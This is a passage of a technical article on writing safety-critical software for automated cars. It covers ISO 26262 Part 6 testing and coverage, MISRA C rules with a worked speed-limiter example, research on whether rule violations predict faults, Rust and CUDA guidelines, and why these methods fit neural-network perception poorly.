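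The first difficulty is timing. If the planner must produce a new path every 50 milliseconds, engineers need to know its worst-case execution time, the longest any cycle can take. An ordinary memory allocator looks for a free block of the right size, and the search time depends on what the program has allocated and released since it started. Test drives may show an average of a few microseconds, but they don't give an upper limit. If one request takes far longer than usual in heavy traffic, a correct braking command may arrive too late.

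The other difficulty is that the heap can run out of memory. Suppose a bug leaves 100 bytes unreleased in every cycle. At 20 cycles a second, the program loses 7.2 megabytes an hour. With 50 megabytes to spare, it fails after about seven hours, so the bug would show up in a long taxi shift but not in a two-hour test drive. Fragmentation can cause a failure even without a leak. The heap may have 10 megabytes free, but if no single gap is larger than one megabyte, a request for two megabytes will fail. Either failure is dangerous when nobody is ready to take over driving.

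Part 6 allows dynamic objects if the software tests for problems while creating them. These tests can catch a failed memory request, but they don't make more memory available or limit how long the request takes. The program still needs a planned response to the failure.

A common alternative is to reserve space for a fixed number of objects, say 200. Engineers must then decide what happens to the 201st, for example whether to drop the object furthest from the car's path. That decision may be hard, but they can review and test it before the car is on the road. The Rust consortium points out that programs without a heap allocator have fixed memory limits and worst-case timing that is easier to analyse. Some teams compromise by allocating all memory at start-up, before the car moves.

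### Verifying the units

The marks for unit verification change with the ASIL. A walk-through, in which the author leads colleagues through the code, is highly recommended at ASIL A but has no recommendation at C or D. Inspection, a more formal review, is highly recommended from B upwards. Static code analysis and tests based on requirements are highly recommended at every level. Formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, is only recommended (+) at C and D and has no recommendation at A or B.

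Two other methods become highly recommended only at D: fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt a value to see whether the software handles it, and measuring how much time and memory a unit uses. Several of these methods assume readable code or a complete specification, which makes them hard to apply to neural networks.

Abstract interpretation, a kind of static analysis, works out the range of values that each variable could have. MathWorks gives the example of a function that divides by its input. The division fails only if the input is zero, and a tool may be able to prove that it never is, which ordinary tests can't do for all inputs. MathWorks also suggests that checks for run-time errors establish that the code has no unintended functionality. This seems too strong, because a function that wrongly brakes for shadows can still run without run-time errors.

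### Coverage, with a braking decision as an example

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Table 9 of Part 6 lists three measures, each more demanding than the one before. Statement coverage is the share of statements that have run at least once. Branch coverage also requires the tests to take each outcome of a decision. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

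According to the tool vendor Qt, ISO 26262 highly recommends statement coverage at ASIL A and B. It recommends branch coverage at A and highly recommends it from B upwards. At D, it also highly recommends MC/DC. Statement coverage alone can miss cases because code often has an "if" with no "else". One test in which the condition is true runs every statement but doesn't check what happens when the condition is false.

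Suppose a car should brake if an object is in its path (A) and the time to collision is short (B), or if someone has pressed the emergency stop (C). In code, the decision is `(A && B) || C`, where `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". There are eight possible cases:

| Case | A: object in path | B: collision soon | C: emergency stop | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes |
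| 2 | true | true | false | yes |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes |
| 4 | true | false | false | no |
| 5 | false | true | true | yes |
| 6 | false | true | false | no |
| 7 | false | false | true | yes |
| 8 | false | false | false | no |

Branch coverage needs only one "yes" and one "no", so cases 2 and 8 are enough. For MC/DC, the tester looks for pairs of cases that differ in one condition and have different results:

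- Cases 2 and 6 differ only in A, and the answer changes from yes to no.
- Cases 2 and 4 do the same for B.
- Cases 3 and 4 do the same for C.

Cases 2, 3, 4 and 6 therefore achieve full MC/DC. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

If the programmer typed `(A || B) || C` by mistake, the car would brake for any object in its path, however far away. Cases 2 and 8 would still give the right answers, so tests that achieve full branch coverage can miss the bug. Full MC/DC of the faulty code requires case 4, in which the car brakes when it should not.

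But MC/DC can't reveal a condition that the programmer forgot. If the code were `A && B`, cases 2, 4 and 6 would achieve full MC/DC and pass, even though the emergency stop would do nothing. A test written from the emergency stop requirement would reveal the fault. Engineers therefore derive tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find what those tests missed, instead of writing tests only to raise the coverage figure.

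### Integration and testing of the embedded software

Units that work on their own can still fail when combined. For example, one unit may send a speed in km/h to another that reads it as m/s, or two tasks may each wait for the other to release some data. Integration testing therefore concentrates on requirements-based tests and interface tests, both of which are highly recommended at all levels. Measuring time and memory use is also highly recommended at all levels at this stage, because the components now share a processor. Fault injection is highly recommended from ASIL C, whereas for unit testing it is highly recommended only at ASIL D.

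Coverage at this stage is coarser. Function coverage counts the functions that have run, and call coverage counts the places in the code from which they have been called. The two figures can differ because a function with three call sites may have run from only one. Qt lists both measures as recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D.

The last step tests the whole software against its safety requirements in an environment that represents the target. Tests on a desktop computer are useful earlier, but the car's processor may have different timing, and the compiler for that processor may translate the same source code differently. A team that runs its unit tests outside the target environment has to show that the results still apply to the code in the vehicle.

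### Tools, existing components and field experience

A compiler bug can put a fault into correct code, and a faulty analysis tool can miss one, so Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires teams to consider how far they can trust their tools. As ZVEI explains the classification, a tool that can neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one needs no qualification. Otherwise, the team judges how confident it can be of preventing or noticing the tool's mistakes. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1, medium gives 2 and low gives 3. Only levels 2 and 3 require qualification.

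The level depends on how the team uses the tool. In ZVEI's example, a code generator gets level 3 if nobody systematically checks its output, but level 1 if the team fully verifies the generated code. A static analyser that looks for array errors may get level 3 because no other test concentrates on those errors. Removing a tool can invalidate the classification of another tool whose work it duplicated. To qualify a tool, a team can validate it, assess how its supplier developed it, show that the supplier followed a safety standard, or present evidence from earlier use.

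Existing software needs a justification too. In Part 8, ISO (2018) gives operating systems, communication software and libraries as examples of off-the-shelf elements. A company can qualify such a component for its intended use, or buy one that the supplier developed as a safety element out of context. In the second case, the supplier provides a safety manual listing its assumptions. ZVEI stresses that the buyer must check those assumptions against the real vehicle and add safety measures where they don't match. The buyer must also ensure that functions the vehicle doesn't need stay inactive.

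Most open-source components have no such qualification. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium says this is true of Rust libraries and operating systems, and that users must qualify each one for their own context. Some Rust compilers are qualified for up to ASIL D, so a project may have a qualified compiler but still depend on unqualified libraries.

A long record in the field can sometimes replace the normal process through a "proven in use" argument, though Schildbach describes this as an exception. For ASIL D, the observed incident rate must be below one per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would take about 114 years to accumulate a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours, even with no incidents. The company must also analyse any changes to the software since it collected the data. The argument is therefore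 realistic for a simple, stable component in millions of cars, but not for a driving stack that changes every week.

### Independent confirmation and the safety case

According to ZVEI, colleagues other than the author first review each document or piece of code. Auditors, often from the quality department, then check whether the project team follows the processes it promised to follow. At higher ASILs, a safety assessor judges whether the product has achieved functional safety. The higher the ASIL, the more independent the assessor must be from the development team. There is no established qualification scheme for assessors, so the industry relies on their experience and reputation.

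ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) requires confirmation measures to stay at the ASIL of the original safety goal after ASIL decomposition. For example, two ASIL B(D) steering checks may use ASIL B methods for much of their development, but they still need independent confirmation at ASIL D.

The assessor's main document is the safety case, ISO 26262's term for the argument that the safety requirements are complete and that the work products satisfy them. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) divides it into a goal, an argument and evidence. In an example with the same three parts from the software company itemis, the claim is that the car has achieved the ASIL D safety goal of avoiding unintended braking. The argument is that the team has implemented and verified all the requirements derived from that goal, and that the analysis of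 remaining faults meets its targets. The evidence consists of the hazard analysis, safety analyses, reviews, test results and measurements.

A safety case needs an argument for why the tests are enough, as well as the passed tests themselves. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (2020) notes that the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 permits release for production only with sufficient evidence of functional safety, which the safety case can provide. Salay and Czarnecki add that the argument must cover whether the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough. Test results help little with this because engineers derive the tests from the requirements they already have.

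## What MISRA C requires of source code, and whether the rules prevent faults

Part 6 recommends using a language subset, which for C is usually MISRA C. C needs a subset because its standard does not fully define what some programs do. Such a program may compile without a warning and pass its tests, then behave differently when the compiler or processor changes.

### Behaviour that the C standard leaves open

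Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*, sort the open cases by how much freedom the compiler has. Three kinds matter for safety:

- With **implementation-defined** behaviour, each compiler maker chooses what happens and documents the choice. The size of an ordinary integer is an example. A distance of 40,000 millimetres fits in a 32-bit integer but not in a signed 16-bit one.
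- With **unspecified** behaviour, the standard allows two or more outcomes and the compiler may pick any of them each time. If one expression calls two functions that both read a sensor, either call may come first.
- With **undefined** behaviour, the standard sets no requirements at all. The program may crash, give a wrong number or appear to work.

Shifting a 32-bit number left by 32 places is undefined in C. Intel processors since the 286 use only the lowest five bits of the shift count, so they treat a shift by 32 as a shift by 0 and leave the number unchanged. A programmer might instead expect zero, because all the original bits have moved out. If the C standard required zero, compilers for these processors would have to add a test to many shifts. C leaves the case undefined to keep programs fast, and it omits run-time checks on array limits for the same reason.

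Compilers may also assume that undefined behaviour never happens. For example, a programmer might check for overflow by testing whether `x + 1 < x` for a signed integer `x`. This can be true only if the addition overflows, which is undefined, so an optimising compiler may delete the test from the software that runs in the car, even though it works in a debug build.

These cases occur in ordinary code. *Language subsetting in an industrial context* (Hatton, 2005) gives the example `a[i] = ++i`, which changes `i` and uses it in the same expression. In earlier measurements, Hatton found similar code about once in every 7,000 lines of C.

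### Rules, directives and the limits of tools

A MISRA guideline is either a rule or a directive. Whether a program complies with a rule, such as the ban on recursion, depends only on its source code. Checking compliance with a directive also requires other information, such as design documents. For example, one directive requires code that reviewers can trace to documented requirements, which no tool can check from the code alone.

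Each guideline is also categorized as mandatory, required or advisory. A project may never violate a mandatory guideline, and may violate a required one only with a deviation, which is a documented and approved departure. It should follow advisory guidelines as far as is reasonably practical, and must record any violations, but these don't need a formal deviation. MISRA (2020) lets a project make guidelines stricter, for example by treating an advisory one as required. A project may also disapply advisory guidelines if it documents why, but it can't downgrade required or mandatory ones.

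MISRA C also classifies each rule as decidable or undecidable. A decidable rule depends only on what is known at compile time, such as the types of variables, so a correct tool can always determine whether the code complies. An undecidable rule depends on what happens when the program runs, such as what value a variable holds or whether execution reaches a certain line.

No tool can settle an undecidable rule in every case. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program breaks the rule against reading a variable before setting it. If a program obeys the rule and a final line that reads an unset variable is added, the new program breaks the rule exactly when the original reaches its end. The tool could therefore also determine whether the original program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do.

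For some code, tools can report only a possible violation. In MISRA's example, a function passes the address of an unset variable to a second function and then returns the variable. Whether the variable has a value by then depends on the second function, which may be in another file. Reporting every doubtful case produces false alarms, while reporting none leaves violations for people to find. Bagnara and colleagues count 40 guidelines, out of 173 in the edition they used, that need or greatly benefit from this kind of analysis of a program's behaviour.

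Programmers can often avoid the problem by writing more cautiously than the rule demands. If they give every variable a value where they declare it, nobody has to work out whether some path leaves it unset. If they don't call functions through pointers, a tool can find recursion by looking for cycles in the graph of which functions call which.

### A speed limiter with four violations

The following function should keep a requested speed within the limit for the current road zone. Zones are numbered from 0 to 3, and speeds are in km/h.

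```c
uint16_t limit_speed(uint16_t request, uint8_t zone)
{
    static const uint16_t max_speed[4] = { 30U, 50U, 80U, 120U };
    uint16_t limit;

    if (zone <= 4U)
    {
        limit = max_speed[zone];
    }

    if (request > limit)
        request = limit;

    return request;
}
```

It compiles, and it gives the right answer for all four zones. It also breaks at least four rules, numbered here as in the 2012 edition:

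| Code | Rule | Category | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `zone <= 4U` lets through 4, but the last element is number 3 | 18.1: stay within the array | Required | The function reads whatever follows the array in memory. If that is 65,535, the car has no effective limit |
| `limit` has no value if `zone` is above 4 | 9.1: do not read unset variables | Mandatory | The limit is leftover data, or the compiler assumes the case never happens and removes the check on `zone` |
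| `request = limit` | 17.8: do not modify parameters | Advisory | Someone later adds a line that logs `request`, and the log shows the limited speed instead of the requested one |
| The second `if` has no braces | 15.6: enclose the body in braces | Required | Someone adds an indented second line that sets a warning flag, and it runs every time |

The first two violations are already faults, but they take effect only if another part of the software sends a wrong zone number. A test with zone 5 might still pass if the leftover data happened to be a plausible limit. The other two don't affect the program as it stands, but they make a mistake more likely when somebody changes it.

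A corrected version looks like this:

```c
#define ZONE_COUNT 4U
#define FALLBACK_LIMIT 30U

uint16_t limit_speed(uint16_t request, uint8_t zone)
{
    static const uint16_t max_speed[ZONE_COUNT] = { 30U, 50U, 80U, 120U };
    uint16_t limit = FALLBACK_LIMIT;
    uint16_t result = request;

    if (zone < ZONE_COUNT)
    {
        limit = max_speed[zone];
    }

    if (result > limit)
    {
        result = limit;
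    }

    return result;
}
```

To correct the code, the programmer has to decide what it should do when the zone is invalid, which the first version left open. Even a limit of 30 km/h, which seems cautious, could be dangerous, because if the zone number became corrupted on a motorway, the car might brake hard from 120 km/h in front of a lorry. MISRA C requires `limit` to have a value but doesn't specify which one. That value should come from the hazard analysis and the safety requirements.

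### Deviations and what "MISRA compliant" means

Some violations are necessary. If the wheel speed arrives in a hardware register at a fixed address, the program has to convert that integer address to a pointer. An advisory rule in the 2012 edition discourages such conversions because the resulting pointer may be invalid. A project that has made the rule required would write a deviation for this case.

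The deviation record names the guideline, describes the circumstances in which a violation is acceptable, and gives the reason, the technical background and any precautions. Reviewers must be able to find every place in the code where the deviation applies. MISRA does not accept the developer's convenience as a reason, or a violation that a reasonable alternative would avoid. A designated technical authority must consent to the deviation.

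MISRA accepts four kinds of justification for violating a guideline. The violation may improve the overall quality of the code without loss of safety or security, or it may provide access to hardware. The other two concern adopted code, which comes from outside the project. Two files may each comply but violate a guideline in combination, or the adopted code may have been written without MISRA in mind. In the last case, the team must still show that the violations do not compromise safety or security. This could be a lot of work for a driving stack with dozens of adopted libraries.

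Most deviations follow familiar patterns, so MISRA and individual companies publish deviation permits. A permit describes one pattern in advance, and later deviation records can refer to it. MISRA's own permits for the 2012 edition mainly cover hardware access and automatically generated code.

A claim of MISRA C compliance covers a project, not a whole company. The project should have an enforcement plan that lists how it checks each guideline, which tools and versions it uses, and where people have to check by hand. A re-categorization plan records which guidelines the project made stricter or disapplied. The result is a guideline compliance summary, which PVS-Studio, a maker of analysis tools, describes as a table listing each guideline, its category and whether the project meets it.

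MISRA writes that compliance "is not a rigidly defined concept" and leaves the customer and supplier to negotiate the acceptance criteria. A product with three deviations and one with three hundred can therefore both be compliant, so a buyer learns more from the compliance summary and deviation records than from the claim of compliance.

### MISRA C:2025 and code written by AI

MISRA C:2025 has 223 guidelines. SciTools' *MISRA C 2025* lists 22 as mandatory, 154 as required and 47 as advisory. According to Perforce's *MISRA C 2025*, the new edition added four guidelines to the 2023 edition's 221 and removed two. AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* reports that the company's own analysis tool supports 222 of the 223 guidelines. Support means that the tool looks for violations, but for undecidable rules it may report only a possible violation.

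LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025) describes the edition as fine-tuning. One new required rule forbids reading a member of a union, which stores several kinds of data in the same memory, before setting that member. Another forbids tentative definitions in header files. These declare a variable without giving it a value and can create duplicates when several files include the header. The two new advisory rules cover where to declare external variables and how to compare pointers with null.

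The edition also relaxes some restrictions. According to Parasoft, another tool vendor, it no longer applies the rule against multiple return statements in a function by default. Part 6 still highly recommends a single exit, so a team that adopts the new default needs its own justification for the safety assessor.

DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft expedites support for new MISRA C:2025 compliance standard* reports that MISRA C:2025 applies the same guidelines to AI-generated code as to handwritten code. MISRA does, however, let projects disapply certain advisory guidelines for C code that tools generate from graphical models of control systems. Engineers have long worked this way, and MISRA (2025) describes the practice as increasingly common for production software. Some of the advisory guidelines that can be disapplied exist only to help human readers, for example by preventing confusion between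 the letter l and the digit 1. Jill Britton of Perforce told Flaherty, in *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, that these serve little purpose in code that no human will read or modify.

According to Parasoft, the committee's reason for the difference is that a model-based generator translates the same model predictably, so engineers can validate the generator. A language model doesn't guarantee this, so people have to review and test the code it generates.

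*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) used a commercial analysis tool to check C++ code from several models against MISRA C++:2008. None produced fully compliant code, even with clear prompts. DeepSeek's code had the fewest violations, 13, and Meta AI's had the most, 67. The models are now well over a year old, and the figures include no count for human programmers given the same task. The results therefore support checking AI-written code but don't show that it is worse than other code.

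### C++ and the merger with AUTOSAR

MISRA published its first guidelines for C++, the language of most driving stacks, in 2008. They covered the 2003 version of C++ and banned all use of heap memory. The language later changed a great deal, and the 2008 guidelines did not cover the newer features.

AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardises the software architecture of vehicles, published its own guidelines for C++14, the 2014 version of the language, in 2017 to fill the gap. They built on MISRA's 2008 rules and allowed heap memory under certain conditions. For a few years, car companies had two overlapping rule sets. In 2019 the two organisations agreed to merge them. The merged guidelines, MISRA C++:2023, cover C++17 and contain 179 guidelines. AbsInt's release notes list the same check on pointer conversions as rule 5.2.8 in both the 2008 guidelines and AUTOSAR's, and as rule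 8.2.6 in the 2023 edition.

MISRA C++:2023 advises against heap memory but doesn't ban it. Programs that use the heap must manage it automatically, so that releasing memory doesn't depend on a programmer remembering to do it. This makes the rules more realistic for perception and planning code, which uses growing lists throughout. Allocation can still take an unpredictable amount of time or fail because memory runs out, so a project still has to address both problems under Part 6 of ISO 26262.

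C++ is also harder to restrict than C. The C standard has an annex that lists its undefined and unspecified behaviours, but the C++ standard had no equivalent when MISRA wrote its first C++ guidelines. Bagnara and colleagues report that the UK Ministry of Defence paid for work to compile such a list. They also think C++ changes too quickly for industries that need stability. In 2018 the C++ standards committee agreed that it should be willing to consider proposals that would stop existing code from compiling.

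### Rust as an alternative

Rust builds many of MISRA C's restrictions into the language. If a programmer translated the faulty speed limiter into ordinary Rust, the compiler would reject the unset variable and the missing braces. It would also reject the change to the parameter unless the programmer had marked it as mutable.

Rust handles the array error differently, by checking the index while the program runs. An index of 4 would trigger a "panic", which stops normal execution. The panic prevents the car from using a random speed limit, but it also stops the limiter. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium notes that developers must define a panic handler that resets the system safely. In a car without an attentive driver, the reset itself may be hazardous if it takes too long.

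These protections hold only for "safe" Rust. Programmers can switch some of them off in blocks marked `unsafe`, and embedded software typically needs such blocks to access hardware or call C libraries. The consortium recommends a formal policy for justifying `unsafe` blocks, similar to MISRA's process for deviations.

The consortium's analysis of March 2026 finds the main gaps against Part 6 in the tools around the language:

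- Rust tools can measure statement coverage, but not yet branch coverage or MC/DC.
- No tool for abstract interpretation supports Rust, and no conventional data-flow analysis tool exists for it.
- Modelling tools such as Simulink do not generate Rust code.
- The consortium is still writing its coding guidelines, and the standard checking tool has no rule against recursion.

The consortium promotes Rust, so it has little reason to exaggerate these gaps. A team could therefore write a small ASIL B component in Rust today, but it would need another way to argue that its tests were thorough enough.

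### Do violations point to faults?

MISRA C's rules are based mostly on expert judgement. Experts know that an unset variable can cause a failure, but that doesn't show that enforcing more than a hundred rules reduces the number of faults in a program. Hatton doubted that it does, and argued that full compliance could increase the number.

Hatton ran two analysis tools on seven commercial packages with about 135,000 lines of C in total, including an engine management system, a car instrument package and a racing car's control system. The comparison covered about 80% of the rules in the 1998 and 2004 editions of MISRA C, because the rest were too ambiguous to set up. The 2004 edition produced 29% fewer false positives than the 1998 edition, but still about 35 for each real fault.

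This ratio matters because every change to a program can introduce a new fault. Suppose the tools find *f* real faults and *g* harmless violations, and programmers correct them all. If each correction has a probability *p* of introducing a fault, they remove *f* faults and add *p*(*f* + *g*). Compliance makes the program worse if

*p*(*f* + *g*) > *f*.

Hatton takes *f* as 8 per 1,000 lines, from earlier measurements of commercial C. At a ratio of 1 to 35, *g* is 280. For *p*, Hatton uses a 1984 study by Edward Adams, who found that about 15% of corrections introduced a new fault. The 288 corrections would then add about 43 faults while removing 8. To break even, programmers would have to get *p* down to 1 in 36, or about 2.8%.

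The value of *p* has the weakest support, because Adams studied repairs of faults in released software, which are often difficult. Adding braces around a single line or a suffix to a constant is much safer, but changing the types in a calculation is not, so the argument is more convincing for some rules than for others. The value of *f* is also an assumption, because Hatton did not trace the warnings in the seven packages to actual failures and supposed that MISRA C would catch all the faults that such tools can detect.

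Hatton also found that five of the seven packages violated the C standard itself, apparently without their compilers reporting it. Checking the code against the first rule in MISRA C, which requires compliance with the language standard, would have exposed these violations.

### Following violations through a project's history

Two studies at the Dutch chip company NXP compared rule violations with recorded faults. *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008) examined the driver software for a small card that let phones receive television, about 91,000 lines of C. The test was possible because the developers had not used a coding standard and so hadn't already removed the violations.

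The researchers checked 214 versions against MISRA C:2004 and tracked each violation across versions. They counted a violation as a hit if developers changed or deleted the line while fixing a recorded fault. About 17% of all lines were involved in a fix at some point, so a rule was better than a random choice of lines only if more than 17% of its violations were hits.

The code violated 72 of the 141 rules. For 9 of these, the study's test found that lines breaking the rule were part of a fix more often than chance would predict. For another 29, no line breaking the rule was part of a fix. Violations of one group of rules rose and fell with the number of open faults, but only 7% of those violations were on lines that were part of a fix, a lower rate than the average for all lines.

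Four of the nine successful rules had only two violations each, one of which was a hit. Two lines picked at random would include at least one hit about 31% of the time, so these four results are no evidence that the rules detect faults. The rule against statements that have no effect has the strongest support, with 258 violations and a hit rate of 26%.

The second study, *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009), repeated the test on a larger, more mature component for television sets, over about 40 releases. About 30% of its lines contained a violation, and one rule accounted for 83% of the violations. Releases with more violations per line did not have more faults per line. At the level of individual lines, 10 of the 88 violated rules predicted faults better than chance.

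Boogerd and Moonen found only one rule that succeeded in both projects. It requires programmers to declare functions properly before calling them. Their published tables suggest that a second rule, against combining `++` or `--` with other operators in an expression, also succeeded in both. Both rules address well-known sources of error, and the second would catch Hatton's `a[i] = ++i`.

It is hard to generalise about which rules help prevent faults, because the same rule can be useful in one program and a distraction in another. Hatton ranked the rule on implicit integer conversions as the noisiest in the 2004 edition. In the phone driver, 11% of its violations were hits, which is worse than chance. But in the television component it was one of the ten successful rules, and an architect on the project independently named such conversions as a likely source of known faults.

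There is little later evidence. *Using Software History to Guide Deployment of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) applies its approach to three industrial cases. It also describes a study by Basalaj that ranked 18 projects by faults and by the warnings from a C++ analysis tool. Of the nearly 900 types of warning in that study, 12 rose with the number of faults, but with so many types tested, chance may explain a good part of that result.

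None of this work tested cars or recent editions of MISRA C. The NXP studies are also biased against the rules, because they miss faults that developers fixed by adding lines, such as a forgotten check. More importantly, they measure whether faults later appeared where code violated the rules. A company deciding whether to adopt MISRA C needs instead to compare similar projects that did and did not follow it from the start.

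### The Toyota throttle software

The best-known argument about coding rules in vehicles concerns Toyota's electronic throttle control. After drivers reported cars accelerating by themselves, NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine the system in the Camry. In their 2011 report, the engineers counted more than 7,000 violations of 35 selected MISRA C rules. They found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed incidents.

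Michael Barr, an embedded-software consultant, later studied Toyota's source code on behalf of the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal crash. He testified in 2013 that the code contained more than 80,000 violations of MISRA C:2004 and that a software failure could leave the throttle open. The jury found Toyota liable, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages.

The number of violations is weak evidence about the cause of any crash. NASA analysed about 280,000 lines of Toyota's code. If Barr's count covers roughly the same code, it had about 290 violations per 1,000 lines, almost exactly the rate that Hatton's figures imply for ordinary commercial C.

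Barr's case depended on particular defects, including a task that could stop running without the safety mechanisms reliably detecting it, and a stack (the memory for active function calls) that could overflow. The software also used recursion, which MISRA C forbids and which can cause such an overflow. That violation is more relevant to the alleged failure than tens of thousands of others, but nobody has shown that a stack overflow caused the crash.

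### Prevention, review and analysis

Bagnara and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by saying that MISRA C was never a method for finding bugs. A violation marks a dangerous construct but is not necessarily an error. A programmer may use the construct if it is necessary and safe and a colleague can quickly be convinced of both. They describe this process as a guided peer review.

Their example is the rule against reading unset variables. A tool may be able to prove that a program always sets a variable before reading it, even if the assignments are scattered through nested loops. But a reviewer must still check that the variable has the *correct* value, and if that takes more than a minute per variable, the code is too hard to review. They would prefer a simpler check that rejects such code, even though it contains no fault. Boogerd and Moonen's method would count that rejection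 as a false positive.

MISRA C also helps analysis tools by banning or limiting unions, unrestricted pointer conversions and backward jumps, which are among the hardest features of C to analyse. If programmers avoid them, a tool can prove more about a program and raise fewer false alarms.

This reply is reasonable, but the benefit it proposes is also unmeasured. Bagnara and colleagues offer no data on whether MISRA C shortens reviews or helps reviewers find more faults. All three worked at BUGSENG, which sells MISRA checking tools, and Roberto Bagnara was a member of the MISRA C working group.

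Both sides agree that late corrections are dangerous. MISRA warns that a project which first checks for compliance near the end will spend a lot of time on rework and may introduce defects. It also accepts that the risk of rewriting code with a proven record may outweigh the benefit. Boogerd and Moonen suggest starting with a small set of rules and adding those that predict faults in the project's own history. That may well be the best way to improve an existing driving stack, but it doesn't justify a claim of MISRA compliance, because a project can't drop required rules just because they have never predicted a fault.

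## Learned perception: where methods written for code stop applying

MISRA C and Part 6 of ISO 26262 are designed for programs that people write and other people can read. Perception software contains plenty of such code, but what it recognises depends mainly on a neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers that a computer has adjusted using example images.

Suppose a car uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. At dusk, a man crosses the road carrying a large cardboard box that hides his upper body. The network gives the part of the image containing him a pedestrian score of 0.31. The detector reports a pedestrian only when the score is above 0.5, so it reports nothing and the car doesn't brake. The camera, memory and processor all worked, the result arrived on time, and the program has no bug.

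### Weights, inference code and training pipeline

The adjusted numbers are the network's weights, and this detector might have 30 million of them. The inference code runs in the car. It reads each image, combines it with the weights and turns the result into a list of pedestrians. The training pipeline runs on servers long before the car is sold. It feeds labelled images to the network and changes the weights step by step to reduce the errors. Each part could be responsible for a missed pedestrian:

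| Part | MISRA guidelines | ISO 26262 | A fault that could hide a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Don't apply, because weights are data | Protects them from corruption and mix-ups between versions | A memory error changes a weight |
| Inference code | Apply to the parts in C and C++ | All of Part 6 applies | The code swaps the red and blue channels of the image |
| Training pipeline | Rarely apply, because most of it is in Python | Part 8's rules on confidence in tools apply | A script discards images of partly hidden people |

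Engineers can separate some of these causes by replaying the recorded image on another computer with the released weights. If the score there is 0.85, something in the car corrupted the data or the calculation. If an independently written program also gives 0.31, the inference code is probably correct and the weights are the problem. Working out why the weights are bad is much harder, because a pipeline bug, a shortage of suitable images and a limit on what the network can learn may all produce the same score.

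Cars have long contained important numbers that are not code, such as the table of fuel quantities in an engine controller. Part 6 has an annex for such calibration data, and engineers following it specify the valid values and purpose of each item. That works for a fuel table because an engineer can say what every entry means and what range is sensible. A single weight in the detector has no such meaning, and the network can miss the man with the box even when all 30 million weights are in range.

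The rules on tools also fit the training pipeline poorly. In ZVEI's classification, a code generator needs no qualification if the team fully verifies its output. The training pipeline outputs weights, which nobody can fully verify, so the pipeline would probably need the strictest treatment. Even then, qualification would show only that the pipeline processes images as its developers intended, not that they chose the right images.

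*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a network that estimates battery charge, therefore first identifies which parts stay under ISO 26262. The model and the AI system around it fall under ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

### Inference code on a GPU

The inference code is ordinary software, but it usually runs on a GPU, a processor that does thousands of simple calculations at once, because a detector may need billions of multiplications per image. Developers program NVIDIA's GPUs in CUDA C++, the company's extension of C++. The main program runs on an ordinary processor, called the host. It reserves memory on the GPU, copies the image there, launches a series of small programs called kernels and copies the result back.

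Part 6 applies to all of this, but several of its recommendations are hard to follow. It highly recommends restricting pointers from ASIL B upwards, yet a CUDA program can hardly do without them. When the host reserves GPU memory, it receives an address that is usually valid only on the GPU. Because this address looks like any other pointer, the compiler may accept code that uses it on the wrong processor. CUDA programs also normally request GPU memory while running. A team can move its own requests to start-up, but the libraries it uses may make more later.

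Many programs use NVIDIA's cuDNN and cuBLAS libraries for standard neural-network operations. NVIDIA distributes these in compiled form, so a car company can't check the source against MISRA or measure how much of it the tests cover. The company has to rely on the supplier's evidence or qualify the library as a component under Part 8.

Timing is also hard to guarantee, because the GPU schedules its own groups of threads and manufacturers publish little about how it does so. If a lane detector and a pedestrian detector share a GPU, one can delay the other, and engineers have no firm upper limit for the delay.

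GPU errors can also go unnoticed. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Guidelines for Robust and Safety Critical Programming* (2023) explains that the host program continues while a kernel runs separately on the GPU. A successful launch means only that the GPU has accepted the work. If the kernel fails later, some subsequent call returns an error code that doesn't identify the failed operation. A host program that doesn't check for errors might read a list of pedestrians left in memory from the previous image. That would be a malfunction under ISO 26262, even though the result on the road could look the same as in the case of the man with the box.

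MISRA's guidelines do not cover CUDA. Simon and Aarsaether write in *Coding Guidelines and Automated Rule Checking for Reliable and Safe CUDA Development* that a MISRA check flags CUDA as an illegal language extension. NVIDIA's guidelines are meant to fill this gap. They cover only the differences between CUDA and standard C++, and NVIDIA tells developers to use them alongside a rule set such as MISRA's. They contain 36 rules and 5 directives, and each rule is mandatory, required or advisory, as in MISRA C. For example, developers should use a function pointer only on the processor where the program obtained it. The safety-critical rules also forbid callbacks, which are functions that CUDA runs on the host when GPU work reaches a certain point, and forbid kernels from launching other kernels.

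The guidelines are weaker than MISRA's in some respects. NVIDIA treats directives as suggestions that tools should not enforce, whereas a MISRA directive can be mandatory or required. The rule on checking for errors after a library call is only advisory, although a project can make it stricter. NVIDIA accepts that almost all production software relies on some undefined behaviour. No rule bans allocating memory at run time or limits how long a kernel runs, so the team still has to solve the memory and timing problems under Part 6.

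Checking tools are now available. Qt, where Simon and Aarsaether work, sells one that covers all of NVIDIA's rules. A team can use such a tool to bring its GPU code fairly close to the standard Part 6 sets for other code, but this does not change the score of 0.31 that the detector gives the man with the box.

### Why a trained network does not fit Part 6

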